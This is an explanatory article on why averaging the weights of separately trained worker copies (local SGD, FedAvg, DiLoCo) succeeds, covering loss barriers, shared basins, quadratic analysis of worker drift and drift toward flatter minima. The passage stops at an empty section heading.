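# Why model averaging can succeed in distributed training: workers converging to a common basin of the loss landscape

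## Training in separate copies and averaging the weights

Model averaging trains one neural network on several groups of machines that seldom communicate. Each group trains its own complete copy of the network alone for many steps, on its own stream of data. The groups then average their copies weight by weight, and each continues training from the average. Language models trained this way have matched models produced by ordinary, tightly coupled training. It is less obvious why the method works, because averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a useless network.

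A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over the training examples. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the word that comes next. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight. If that landscape were a single bowl (a convex function), the point halfway between two low points would also be low. But a neural network's loss is non-convex, with many valleys separated by ridges.

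The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and it points uphill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient g from a small random batch of examples, then moves the weights θ a short distance in the opposite direction. The update is θ ← θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. Language-model developers mostly use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients.

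### The cost of communicating at every step

Data-parallel training, the standard method, divides each batch among workers. Each worker holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its part of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and all take the same step. Because the copies start identical, they stay identical, and the result is the same as training on one machine with the whole batch.

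Standard training exchanges the full gradient at every step, which means every few hundred milliseconds. A gradient has one entry per weight, so at four bytes each, a model with a billion weights has a four-gigabyte gradient, which takes 32 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one building and join them with very fast cables. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the best-known averaging method for language models, lists further problems: each added device is one more that can fail and halt the run, and chips of different speeds work together badly.

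Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. A data-parallel run that could shrink when hardware broke and grow again later spent 88% of its time on useful steps with 150,000 chips, but only 40% with 2.4 million. Dividing the larger cluster into 16 groups that do not wait for one another raised this to 86%.

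### Local SGD, FedAvg and DiLoCo

In local SGD, each worker takes several optimizer steps alone before the workers average their weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential version, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it to train on data that stays on people's phones, where upload speeds were a megabyte per second or less, far slower than in a data centre. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone runs SGD on its own data and returns its new weights, and the server averages them, counting phones with more examples more heavily.

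Training on phones also made it necessary to specify how the workers' data relate to each other. In the homogeneous, or IID (independent and identically distributed), case, the training examples are assigned to workers at random, so the loss on any one worker's data equals, in expectation, the loss on all the data. Data on phones are heterogeneous, or non-IID, because one person's messages are not a random sample of everyone's. A worker's own loss may therefore be a poor guide to the overall loss.

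DiLoCo adapts the scheme to language models. Each round starts with k workers sharing the same weights θ and goes as follows.

1. Every worker copies θ.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data. Worker i ends at weights θᵢ.
3. Each worker subtracts its final weights from its starting weights. The difference θ − θᵢ is its pseudo-gradient, or outer gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients:

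   Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

5. A second, outer optimizer applies Δ to θ as though Δ were an ordinary gradient. The result is the shared model for the next round.

Step 3 subtracts the end weights from the starting weights. A worker has moved downhill, so this difference points uphill, as a gradient does, and the name "pseudo-gradient" fits. Some papers subtract the other way round and add the result. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) had already used this difference in place of a gradient in a general-purpose optimizer, and proved that training still converges with several adaptive ones.

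Douillard and colleagues settled on H = 500, so that a run of 64,000 steps needed only 128 exchanges. Each worker keeps AdamW's running averages to itself, since sharing them tripled the traffic for no significant gain. For the outer optimizer they chose SGD with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum v of past pseudo-gradients. In the form that common software uses, the update is

v ← βv + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + βv),

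with an outer learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum β of 0.9.

Several older methods are special cases of this recipe. If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the new shared weights are θ − Δ = θ − (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ) = (1/k) Σᵢ θᵢ, which is the average of the workers' weights. If each worker also uses SGD and has the same amount of data, this is FedAvg. An outer learning rate below 1 moves the shared weights only part of the way to the average, and one above 1 moves them past it.

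Plain averaging of the workers' weights, done for a single round, is a one-time merge, a practice that developed separately among people who combine several fine-tuned versions of one published model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) makes the link explicit. In the merging literature, a "task vector" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and a merge adds a scaled sum of task vectors to the original weights. DiLoCo with outer SGD repeats this every round, with the last shared model as the original.

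With H = 1 and SGD as the inner optimizer, this method is equivalent to data-parallel training. Worker i takes one step of size ηᵢₙ and reaches θ − ηᵢₙgᵢ, so its pseudo-gradient is ηᵢₙgᵢ, and the average across workers is the ordinary averaged gradient times ηᵢₙ. The equivalence depends on SGD, because AdamW rescales each worker's gradient before the averaging, which gives a different result from rescaling the averaged gradient.

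With H = 2, the methods differ even under SGD. Each worker computes its second gradient at its own weights, so the average includes gradients from k different points in the loss landscape. With H = 500, nearly every gradient in Δ is computed away from the shared weights, and whether the sum is useful depends on the shape of the loss between those points.

With momentum, DiLoCo's new weights are usually not the workers' average. With the settings above and v starting at zero, the first outer step is 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times as long as the move from θ to the average. If later pseudo-gradients all equalled the first, the step would grow to seven times the length of that move. Real pseudo-gradients vary from round to round, so the true factor is smaller, but the shared model can still land outside the region that the workers enclose. Explaining why the average is good therefore only partly explains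 why DiLoCo works well.

### How an average can fail

A tiny network shows the danger. The function relu(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of its input x as

relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|.

The input weights are 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Swapping the two units gives the first an input weight of −1 and the second an input weight of 1. The network still computes |x| exactly, because the sum has the same two terms in the other order. Averaging the two versions makes each unit's input weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

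Crisostomi's doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026) shows with a line of matrix algebra that reordering the units in any hidden layer, and reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match, does not change the network's function. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply, so even a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units has more than 10⁷⁴⁹ equivalent versions. Nothing pushes two separately initialized training runs toward the same version.

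McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of a network on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. When the copies started from different random weights, averaging their weights gave a model far worse than either. When they started from the same random weights, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than the better of the two. McMahan and colleagues took this result as a reason to expect FedAvg to work, since it gives all its workers the same weights at the start of each round.

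Suppose two workers in the toy network start from the same version, with input weights 1 and −1, and drift slightly, one to (1.1, −0.9) and the other to (0.9, −1.1). Each is now slightly wrong, but their average, (1, −1), is exactly right. Because the workers started from the same weights, their corresponding units still do the same job, so averaging them makes sense, and here the errors cancel.

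### Barriers, connectivity and basins

To discuss such cases one needs a measure of how bad the ground is between two models. The usual one is the loss barrier. Walk in a straight line from weights θ_A to weights θ_B, evaluate the loss L all the way, and compare the worst point with the two ends:

barrier = max over α of L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)), for α between 0 and 1.

In the toy example, the model at position α has input weights 2α − 1 and 1 − 2α, so it computes |2α − 1|·|x|. This output is correct at α = 0 and α = 1 but zero at α = 1/2. With squared error and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss rises from 0 at either end to 1/3 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1/3.

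This version of the formula follows *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to classification error, tested 30 evenly spaced values of α, and treated a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. Others subtract αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B) instead of the plain mean. The two versions agree when both ends have the same loss but can differ otherwise. If one end has loss 1, the other has loss 3, and the loss rises linearly in between, the first formula gives a barrier of 1 and the second gives 0. Workers with similar data have nearly equal losses, so the difference is small for them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that barriers typically peak at α = 0.5, which corresponds to the plain average of two workers' weights.

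Two trained models ("modes") are linearly mode connected when the loss barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. Researchers have often found a curved path of low loss between two independently trained networks, but this doesn't ensure that their average has low loss, because the average lies on the straight line. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight line usually has low loss only if the models shared the early part of their training or someone has reordered the units of one to match the other. DiLoCo relies on shared training and does no reordering.

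"Basin" is a vaguer word. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, remark that authors often use it for any area where the loss is fairly low, and offer a strict definition: a convex region where the loss is nearly constant and just outside which it is higher. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, drop the demands for a flat floor and for walls. They ask only that no mixture of points in the region have a loss more than ε above the same mixture of the points' losses. With equal shares for k workers that gives

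L(average of the θᵢ) ≤ ε + average of the L(θᵢ).

"Common basin" here roughly means a region that contains all the workers' weights and in which mixing those weights does not raise the loss much.

Checking the workers two at a time is not enough to establish that they all share a common basin. Suppose three workers are mixed in shares a, b and c, which add up to 1, and the loss at each mixture is 27abc. On the line between any two workers the third share is zero, so the loss is zero and every pair is perfectly connected. But at the equal mixture of all three, the loss is 27 × (1/3)³ = 1. Juneja and colleagues point out that connected pairs are necessary for a common basin but not sufficient, and their plots of the plane through three fine-tuned language models show similar bumps in the middle. With 8 or 64 workers, there are many more mixtures off the lines between pairs where such a bump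 could occur.

The inequality above can also lead to a circular explanation. If sharing a basin means that mixtures of the workers' weights have low loss, then their average has low loss by definition, and the shared basin doesn't explain why averaging works. The basin explains the result only if there is evidence for it other than the average's own loss, or if it follows from facts about training, such as how far the workers have moved.

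Most of this vocabulary was developed for finished models, but DiLoCo averages unfinished ones. When workers synchronize halfway through a run, they are still far from any minimum. One can compute a barrier between them, but a low barrier means only that the loss rises little along the line between them at that moment. They might still finish in different basins if trained separately from then on. Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies finish in the same basin by training them to the end without any contact. Copies that fail that test might still average well after 500 steps. DiLoCo's task therefore looks easier than the connectivity experiments might suggest, and those experiments do not directly test it.

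### The argument from a common basin

The usual explanation of why averaging works is that the workers stay in one basin of the loss landscape, and an average of points in one basin has low loss. The workers start each round from the same weights, so their hidden units are in the same order and the swap problem does not arise. They train on similar data, so they descend roughly the same landscape, and they take a limited number of small steps, so they do not drift far apart. The next round starts from the averaged weights, which resets the drift to zero.

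The algorithm starts all workers from the same weights, so if no step is longer than s, two workers can be at most 2Hs apart after H steps. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) analyzes the effect of similar data by tracking the worker gap, the difference between one worker's weights and the average of all workers' weights. When every worker has the same underlying loss, the part of the gradient that they share cancels out of the gap. Random noise in their batches drives the workers apart, and the curvature of the loss amplifies or damps the existing gaps. When the workers have unlike data, there is also a steady pull in different directions.

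The weak step in this argument is inferring that copies whose weights are close together lie in the same basin. The earlier steps don't establish how close the copies must be, and a narrow ridge in the loss can separate even nearby copies. Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee a shared basin either. Frankle and colleagues found large barriers between copies of image classifiers that had started from identical random weights and then trained separately to the end. Whether the inference holds for a given model, learning rate and H has to be measured.

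Douillard and colleagues name linear mode connectivity as an inspiration for much of their work. They note that most earlier methods that use it average models once, at the end of fine-tuning, whereas DiLoCo uses it during training. One of their observations is hard to reconcile with the common-basin explanation. When they gave the workers different kinds of text, each worker seemed to them to fall into a different nearby basin late in training, yet the final model was as good as with randomly distributed data. They based this interpretation on the angles between the workers' pseudo-gradients. Those angles alone cannot show whether a loss barrier separated the workers, because two workers can move at right angles and still have a region of low loss between them.

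A low validation loss after averaging is evidence that the averaged model is good, and low loss barriers among all the workers are evidence that they share a basin. Together, these results don't establish that the shared basin is why the average is good, because other things may be helping. Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, calls the theoretical basis of DiLoCo's performance "mysterious" and studies a simplified version on linear regression, where the loss is a single bowl and any set of workers therefore shares a basin. Even in this setting, with the total batch size and both learning rates fixed, more workers mean more noise in the shared model, though changing the two learning rates can offset part of it. A common basin may keep the average from being useless, but how good the average is also depends on noise and learning rates.

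## Why averaging works inside one basin: the mathematics

When the loss is a single bowl, a few lines of algebra explain why the average of the workers is good. Let θ̄ be the average of the k workers' weights and dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ the gap of worker i. The gaps add up to zero, because θ̄ is the average. A convex loss lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so the plane that touches it at θ̄ sets a floor under every worker's loss:

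L(θᵢ) ≥ L(θ̄) + g·dᵢ,

where g is the gradient at θ̄. Now average both sides over the workers. The term with g disappears, because the gaps cancel, and what remains is

L(θ̄) ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ L(θᵢ).

The averaged model's loss is therefore no higher than the workers' average loss, which is the common-basin inequality with ε = 0. The argument only requires the loss at each worker's position to lie on or above the loss's tangent plane at θ̄, so the loss need not be convex everywhere.

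### The gain from averaging in a quadratic bowl

The bound gives no idea of how much better the average is. That depends on the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. The curvature matrix H_L (the Hessian) collects this information for all directions at once; H alone still counts inner steps. For a quadratic loss H_L is the same everywhere, and the expansion of the loss around θ̄ stops after the curvature term:

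L(θᵢ) = L(θ̄) + g·dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀH_L dᵢ.

Averaging over the workers removes the gradient term again and leaves an exact identity:

(1/k) Σᵢ L(θᵢ) − L(θ̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ ½ dᵢᵀH_L dᵢ.

The left side of the identity is the gain from averaging. The derivation doesn't require the workers to be near the minimum, so the identity also holds for partly trained models.

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(10x² + 0.1y²). The loss surface is a long, narrow valley, steep across (curvature 10) and nearly flat along its length (curvature 0.1).

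| Model | Weights (x, y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | (0.3, 2) | 0.65 |
| Worker 2 | (−0.1, 2.2) | 0.292 |
| Average of the two | (0.1, 2.1) | 0.2705 |

The workers' mean loss is 0.471, so averaging lowers the loss by 0.2005. The identity gives the same number: the workers' gaps from their average are (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1), and ½(10 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.2005. Almost all of this reduction comes from the steep direction, where the workers are on opposite sides of the valley and their average is near the floor. Along the valley, both workers are still about 2 away from the minimum, and averaging can't remove this error because they share it.

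In this example the average has a lower loss than either worker, but the identity only guarantees that its loss is below the workers' mean loss. If worker 2 were at (0, 2), its loss would be 0.2 and the average's would be 0.3125, which is higher than worker 2's but still below the mean of 0.425.

More generally, suppose the positions of k workers vary independently around a common centre, with variance s² in a direction of curvature λ. This scatter adds ½λs² to each worker's expected loss but only ½λs²/k to the averaged model's. Averaging two workers removes half of the extra loss, and averaging eight removes seven eighths.

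### Comparison with data-parallel training

Developers want to know whether the averaged model is as good as the one data-parallel training would have produced from the same gradients, which is a stricter test than outperforming the individual workers.

In a quadratic bowl with SGD it can be exactly as good. The gradient of a quadratic is a linear function of the weights, so the mean of the gradients at the k workers' positions equals the gradient at their average. At each inner step the average therefore moves as follows:

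θ̄ ← θ̄ − η(∇L(θ̄) + mean of the workers' gradient noise).

This is the data-parallel update. If the noise doesn't depend on the weights, the two methods follow the same path however large H is, so communicating more often has no benefit.

The result breaks down once the curvature varies from place to place. In *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020) compared local SGD with a baseline that communicates equally often but uses all the gradients between two exchanges for a single large-batch step. They proved that local SGD strictly dominates this baseline on quadratic losses. On general convex losses it sometimes does better, but they also proved a lower bound on its worst-case error that exceeds the baseline's guaranteed error bound. Convexity therefore keeps the average from being useless, but local SGD makes the best use of the gradients only if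 the curvature also changes little over the region the workers cover.

### How far the workers drift apart

Both the gain from averaging and the danger of leaving the region where a quadratic fits depend on the size of the gaps. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* derives how they grow when all workers draw on the same distribution of data. Each worker takes an SGD step at its own position, and the average moves by the mean of those steps. Subtract the second movement from the first, and the gradient that all workers share cancels. In a direction of curvature λ, what remains is

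new gap = (1 − ηλ) × old gap − η × (the worker's noise minus the mean noise).

The gap is zero at the start of a round. When ηλ is 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9 and adds new noise.

After H steps, the noise that entered q steps before the end has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^q. If the noise is independent from step to step and from worker to worker, the variances of these pieces add. Subtracting the mean noise reduces each worker's noise variance σ² to (1 − 1/k)σ². The result is

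variance of the gap = η²(1 − 1/k)σ² × V, where V = Σ (1 − ηλ)^(2q), summed over q from 0 to H − 1.

The variance factor V is roughly the number of steps whose noise remains at the end of the round. The next table gives V for the 5 inner steps used in most of the paper's experiments and for the 500 used in DiLoCo.

| ηλ | V after 5 steps | V after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 316 |
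| 0 (flat) | 5 | 500 |
| −0.01 (curving downward) | 5.2 | about 1 million |

These figures come from the formula with the curvature held fixed for the whole round, not from measurements on a network. In the steep direction, the factor levels off near 5.3 after about twenty steps because the bowl pulls the worker back as fast as noise pushes it out. In a flat direction, the worker takes a random walk, and its typical distance from the average grows with the square root of H.

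Negative curvature is the dangerous case because two workers on either side of a ridge move away from each other. If ηλ = −0.01, each step multiplies the existing gap between them by 1.01, so the gap grows about 145-fold over 500 steps (1.01⁵⁰⁰), even without new noise.

Putting the gap formula into the quadratic identity gives the loss that scatter costs in one direction, which is also what averaging wins back:

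½λ × variance of the gap = ½(1 − 1/k)ησ² × ηλV.

For ηλ between 0 and 1, the product ηλV never exceeds 1/(2 − ηλ), which is about one half when ηλ is small. After 500 steps it is 0.53 in the table's steep direction and 0.32 in the direction with a hundredth of the curvature. So in a fixed bowl, scatter adds at most about ¼ησ² to the loss per direction, however long the round. Workers can wander far in flat directions, but this raises the loss only a little. This bound is the best mathematical reason to expect that hundreds of inner steps can be harmless, though AdamW, unlike SGD, rescales every step.

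The paper tests a related prediction, that workers should disagree mostly along the steepest directions. This prediction rests on cited measurements in which the noise variance σ² grows with curvature, roughly as λ to a power between 1 and 2. The experiments used local SGD with 4 workers and 5 local steps on three small networks, each trained on 5,000 examples: a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on small photographs, and a two-layer transformer on film-review sentiment. They measured how much of the gradient's component in the steepest directions (ten for the image tasks, two for the text task) lay in the space spanned by recent worker gaps. The share was substantial in all three cases and nearly 100% for the transformer.

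The match was closest when the workers synchronized often. For the two image networks, gaps from rounds of 2 steps captured the steep directions better than gaps from 5 steps, and 10 steps did worst. This fits the assumption of fixed curvature, which becomes less accurate the further a worker moves. The formula is also a reason for caution about applying the result to DiLoCo. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, a direction with ηλ of 0.1 has 69 times the gap variance of one with ηλ of 0.001 after 5 steps, but only 1.7 times after 500.

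Another experiment in the paper started from a partly trained model and split each round's averaged update into its part along the steepest directions and the rest. Training with only the steep part stalled or diverged, while training with only the rest kept pace with ordinary local SGD. In these small networks, then, the useful progress was along the flatter directions, and the disagreement between workers that averaging removes was mostly along the steep directions, which contributed little.

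### What a quadratic model takes for granted

This analysis assumes that one quadratic describes the loss at every worker's position. A quadratic with positive curvature in every direction has only one basin, so the workers share a basin by assumption. We can therefore use this model to work out what follows from a shared basin, but not to prove that one exists.

The loss L(x) = (x² − 1)² has minima at x = 1 and x = −1, with a ridge of height 1 between them. Workers at 0.9 and 1.1 have a mean loss of 0.0401, and their average, at 1, has a loss of 0. The curvature at 1 is 8, so the identity gives a gain of ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04, close to the actual 0.0401. If the workers are at 1 and −1 instead, both have a loss of 0, but their average, at 0, has a loss of 1. The quadratic that fits the valley at 1, 4(x − 1)², does not capture the second valley, and gives a loss of 16 at −1, where the true loss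 is 0.

How close the workers need to be for a guarantee that averaging won't hurt depends on how fast the curvature changes. If it changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the quadratic expansion around the average θ̄ is wrong by at most ρ|d|³/6 for a worker at distance |d|. If the curvature at θ̄ is also at least λ in the direction of every worker, the average is guaranteed a loss no higher than the workers' mean loss as long as no worker is further than 3λ/ρ from it. In flat directions λ is close to zero, so the permitted distance is too, yet those are the directions in which workers move furthest apart. Applying this bound to a real network requires measuring λ and ρ. The alternative is to evaluate the loss between the workers directly.

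### Noise and the number of workers

Within a fixed bowl, Agarwala's linear-regression analysis models noise more exactly than the gap formula because it lets the noise depend on the weights. The noise comes from fitting a random batch instead of all the examples, so it grows with the model's errors. Each worker runs SGD with inner learning rate η, and the outer optimizer is plain SGD with learning rate ν. The expected loss after a round has one part from noise-free descent and one from noise.

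At a fixed batch per worker, going from one worker to k divides the noise part by k, so more workers always help. But each worker adds its own batch, and the total amount of data processed per step grows with k. A fairer comparison with data-parallel training keeps the total batch B fixed and splits it among the workers. The noise part is then a sum of terms s = 1, 2, …, H, whose coefficients are

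ν²η²ˢ kˢ⁻¹ / Bˢ.

The s = 1 term doesn't depend on k, which is consistent with the exact match between local SGD and data-parallel training above. The later terms exist because a worker that a bad batch has pushed off course makes larger errors, so its next batches are noisier. These terms grow with k. With eight workers, the s = 2 term is 8 times as large as with one, and the s = 3 term is 64 times as large. Agarwala proves that this extra noise slows convergence when the curvature is nearly equal in all directions.

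Agarwala's correction divides the inner learning rate by √k and multiplies the outer one by √k, which leaves their product unchanged. Four workers would use half the inner learning rate and twice the outer one. After this change, ν² contributes a factor of k to each coefficient and η²ˢ a factor of k⁻ˢ, which together cancel the factor of kˢ⁻¹. The cancellation is only approximate, because the matrices that multiply the coefficients also depend on η.

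In simulated regression with a total batch of 64, the uncorrected runs with many workers diverged at high learning rates. With the correction, the loss curves for different numbers of workers nearly coincided at low learning rates, and the runs still converged at higher ones. Agarwala also tried the correction on a two-layer network for handwritten digits, with rounds of 10 steps. The curves again agreed well, except early in training with two workers and at large k, where an outer learning rate above 1 made training unstable.

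On the same network, Agarwala replayed single rounds 100 times from saved checkpoints and measured the workers' squared distance from their average. Without the correction, this squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of workers, k. With the correction, it grew much more slowly. The gap formula predicts roughly this. With a fixed total batch, each worker's noise variance is proportional to k, so the squared gap should grow as k(1 − 1/k) = k − 1. The correction divides η² by k, leaving 1 − 1/k, which stays below 1.

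Agarwala also proves that even with a single worker, and so no averaging, an outer learning rate above 1 combined with a smaller inner one can converge faster than SGD at its best learning rate. In the numerical examples, the two-level scheme improved the loss decrease per round by 10–20%. Some of DiLoCo's performance may therefore come from its outer optimizer rather than from any property of the basin.

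On a quadratic loss, an outer optimizer can treat the pseudo-gradient as a gradient because, without noise, it is exactly the gradient of another quadratic. In a direction of curvature λ, H plain gradient steps leave a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᴴ of the error. The pseudo-gradient is the part removed, 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴴ times the error, so the new quadratic has curvature 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴴ in that direction. For H = 500, the new curvature is 1.0 where ηλ is 0.1 and 0.39 where ηλ is 0.001. This reduces a hundredfold difference in curvature to a 2.5-fold one, which makes the new quadratic easier to descend.

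Momentum can spoil this advantage. If the workers remove an error completely within one round, the equations with DiLoCo's outer settings (learning rate 0.7, momentum 0.9) show that ordinary momentum would reduce that error by only about 5% per round in the long run, because the outer optimizer keeps overshooting. Nesterov momentum would reduce it by about 48% per round. In Agarwala's single-worker experiments with AdamW inside the rounds, Nesterov momentum did slightly better than ordinary momentum, with a perplexity of 28.5 against 29.3 on a language model (lower is better) and an error rate of 26.5% against 26.9% on an image classifier.

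According to Agarwala, the main weakness of the analysis is its assumption that the geometry of the loss is fixed. In a real network, the curvature changes during training, partly in response to the optimizer.

### Drift toward flatter minima

Changing curvature gives local steps an effect that a quadratic cannot show. The workers' average moves by the mean of the gradients at the workers' own positions. When the curvature varies, that mean differs from the gradient at the average, and to leading order the difference is itself a gradient:

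mean of ∇L(θᵢ) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + ∇[(1/k) Σᵢ ½ dᵢᵀH_L(θ̄) dᵢ], with the gaps dᵢ held fixed.

The bracketed term is the gain from averaging in the quadratic identity. Each worker lowers the loss at its own parameters, so together they lower their mean loss, which equals the loss at the averaged parameters plus a penalty on curvature. The average therefore moves toward regions where the loss curves less in the directions in which the workers have spread out.

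Consider a valley with the loss ½(1 + y²)x². The loss is zero along its floor, the line x = 0, and the walls get steeper as y moves away from 0. Two workers at (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) average to (0, 1), which is on the floor. A single worker there would not move, because the gradient is zero. But each of the two workers has a gradient of 0.04 in the y direction, so a gradient descent step moves both toward y = 0, where the valley is flattest.

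Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, used this effect to explain why local SGD is sometimes more accurate on new data than data-parallel SGD. They assume that the loss is smooth and that training has nearly reached a continuous surface of local minima, like the valley floor above. On this surface the gradient is nearly zero, so noise drives the motion. They approximate the motion with a stochastic differential equation, which models it as a steady drift plus random diffusion. Data-parallel SGD also drifts toward lower curvature because its noise makes it wander around the surface. Local SGD has an additional drift term because each of its k workers uses a batch k times smaller and so scatters more.

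The strength of the extra drift depends on how long the workers stay apart. In a direction of curvature λ, let x = 2ηλH. Local SGD's drift is then

1 + (k − 1) × (e⁻ˣ − 1 + x)/x

times that of data-parallel SGD with the same total batch. The fraction (e⁻ˣ − 1 + x)/x rises from 0 to 1 as x grows, and it measures how close the gap variance has been, on average over the round, to its plateau. With eight workers the drift is 1.3 times as strong at x = 0.1, 3.6 times at x = 1 and 7.3 times at x = 10. Very long rounds approach a factor of k.

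The theory requires a small learning rate and an H of the order of 1/η. With much shorter rounds the extra drift disappears, while longer rounds carry the workers further from the surface of minima until the approximation eventually fails. Training must also last for about 1/η² steps, since local SGD and data-parallel SGD stay close together over only 1/η steps, as Gu and colleagues prove. The theory also assumes that the surface exists and describes where workers go once they are all near it, so it too presupposes that they share a region of low loss.

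Experiments on image classifiers agreed with these conditions. Gu and colleagues started from partly trained models and used the learning rate that worked best for SGD. Local SGD then beat SGD in test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 with H = 750, and by 0.3 points on the much larger ImageNet with H = 26. The gain vanished when the learning rate was large, and in some runs local SGD did worse than SGD for the first few epochs (passes over the data). Accuracy on ImageNet rose and then fell as H increased. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that stronger drift improves accuracy for ordinary networks on standard benchmarks, but they do not prove it.

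The follow-up paper *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) used the theory to choose H. Its rule increases H in proportion to 1/η² as the learning rate η falls, starting from a minimum of 2 to 8 steps. With a growth coefficient of 0.2, for instance, a learning rate of 0.1 gives H = 4 and one of 0.01 gives H = 400. In this regime the drift is the full k times that of data-parallel SGD. On ImageNet with 16 workers, the rule beat data-parallel training by 0.7 points for a convolutional network and 1.1 points for a vision transformer, with less than a quarter of the communication.

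These runs had higher training loss but better accuracy on new images. This rules out better optimization as the explanation and fits the idea that the workers' noise steers training toward solutions that generalize. A "good" average can therefore mean one with low training loss or one that performs well on new data, and the quadratic identity concerns only the training loss.

Later work tried to produce flatness deliberately. In *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning*, Dimlioglu and Choromanska (2025) measured a valley's width by moving from the average through each worker until the training loss had grown by a chosen factor, such as two. Near a minimum, where the loss is approximately quadratic, the distance moved is proportional to 1/√(curvature), so a longer distance means a flatter direction. Among image classifiers trained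 with periodic partial averaging, wider valleys correlated with a smaller gap between training and validation error.

Dimlioglu and Choromanska also found that when workers only pull toward a common centre, they collapse onto one another late in training, as the learning rate decays. To prevent this, they added a force that pushes each worker away from the average. On ImageNet with four local steps, their method reached a test error of 23.07%, compared with 23.83% for data-parallel SGD, 24.11% for local SGD and 23.49% for the best run with the quadratic rule. In one smaller experiment, they mapped the training error in a plane around the final workers and found the workers spread across a wide basin with an error of about 0.03%. Without the push, the workers collapsed to a point around which the error rose steeply. So workers that end up close together need not be in a wide basin.

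Whether noise favours flat minima is still disputed. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a model of ordinary SGD, without separate workers, in which the answer depends on the data. Their network is a chain of linear layers, which can represent the same function with very different curvature. For example, if the output is u × w × input, then u = w = 1 and u = 10, w = 0.1 give identical predictions. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the total curvature at the minimum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

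They start from earlier results that SGD approximately minimizes the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared size of the batch gradient. At a minimum of the loss, this extra term is ¼ησ² summed over directions, the same form as the upper bound above on how much scatter raises the loss. The term penalizes gradient noise, and the weights with the least noise are not always the flattest. In their model, SGD reached the flattest minimum when label noise was equal across outputs. When some outputs had much noisier labels than others, it reached a sharper minimum, and the sharpness could be arbitrarily high. Small nonlinear networks, including a transformer, also ended up sharper as the label noise became more uneven. For local SGD, it is safer to say that the drift reduces curvature in the directions where noise scatters the workers, and may leave other directions steep.

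The drift may matter less in language-model training than in these image experiments. Gu and colleagues point out in their paper on the quadratic rule that its benefit comes from regularization by noise, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Pretraining a language model makes only a few passes over a huge amount of text, so training loss and loss on new text already differ little.

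## Tests of whether copies of one network stay in the same basin

Researchers can test whether two networks share a basin by measuring the loss of mixtures of their weights. McMahan and colleagues did this with two networks that classify digits, each with two hidden layers of 200 units and 199,210 weights in all. They trained each network on its own 600 randomly chosen images for 240 steps of SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 50. This amounts to 20 passes over the images, roughly the point where such a network begins to overfit them. They then computed the loss on the full training set for 50 mixtures αw + (1 − α)w′, where w and w′ are the weights of the two networks. They varied α from −0.2 to 1.2 to include points slightly beyond each network.

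The loss dipped between the two networks only when they had started from the same weights. The dip probably arose because each network had begun to fit quirks of its own 600 images, and averaging partly cancelled these quirks, as it does with scatter in a quadratic bowl. The comparison favours the average, though, because the average draws on 1,200 images and each original network on only 600. McMahan and colleagues did not compare the average with one network trained on all 1,200. The dip is good evidence that these two networks shared a basin, but they were small and had trained apart for only 240 steps.

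### Copying a network partway through training

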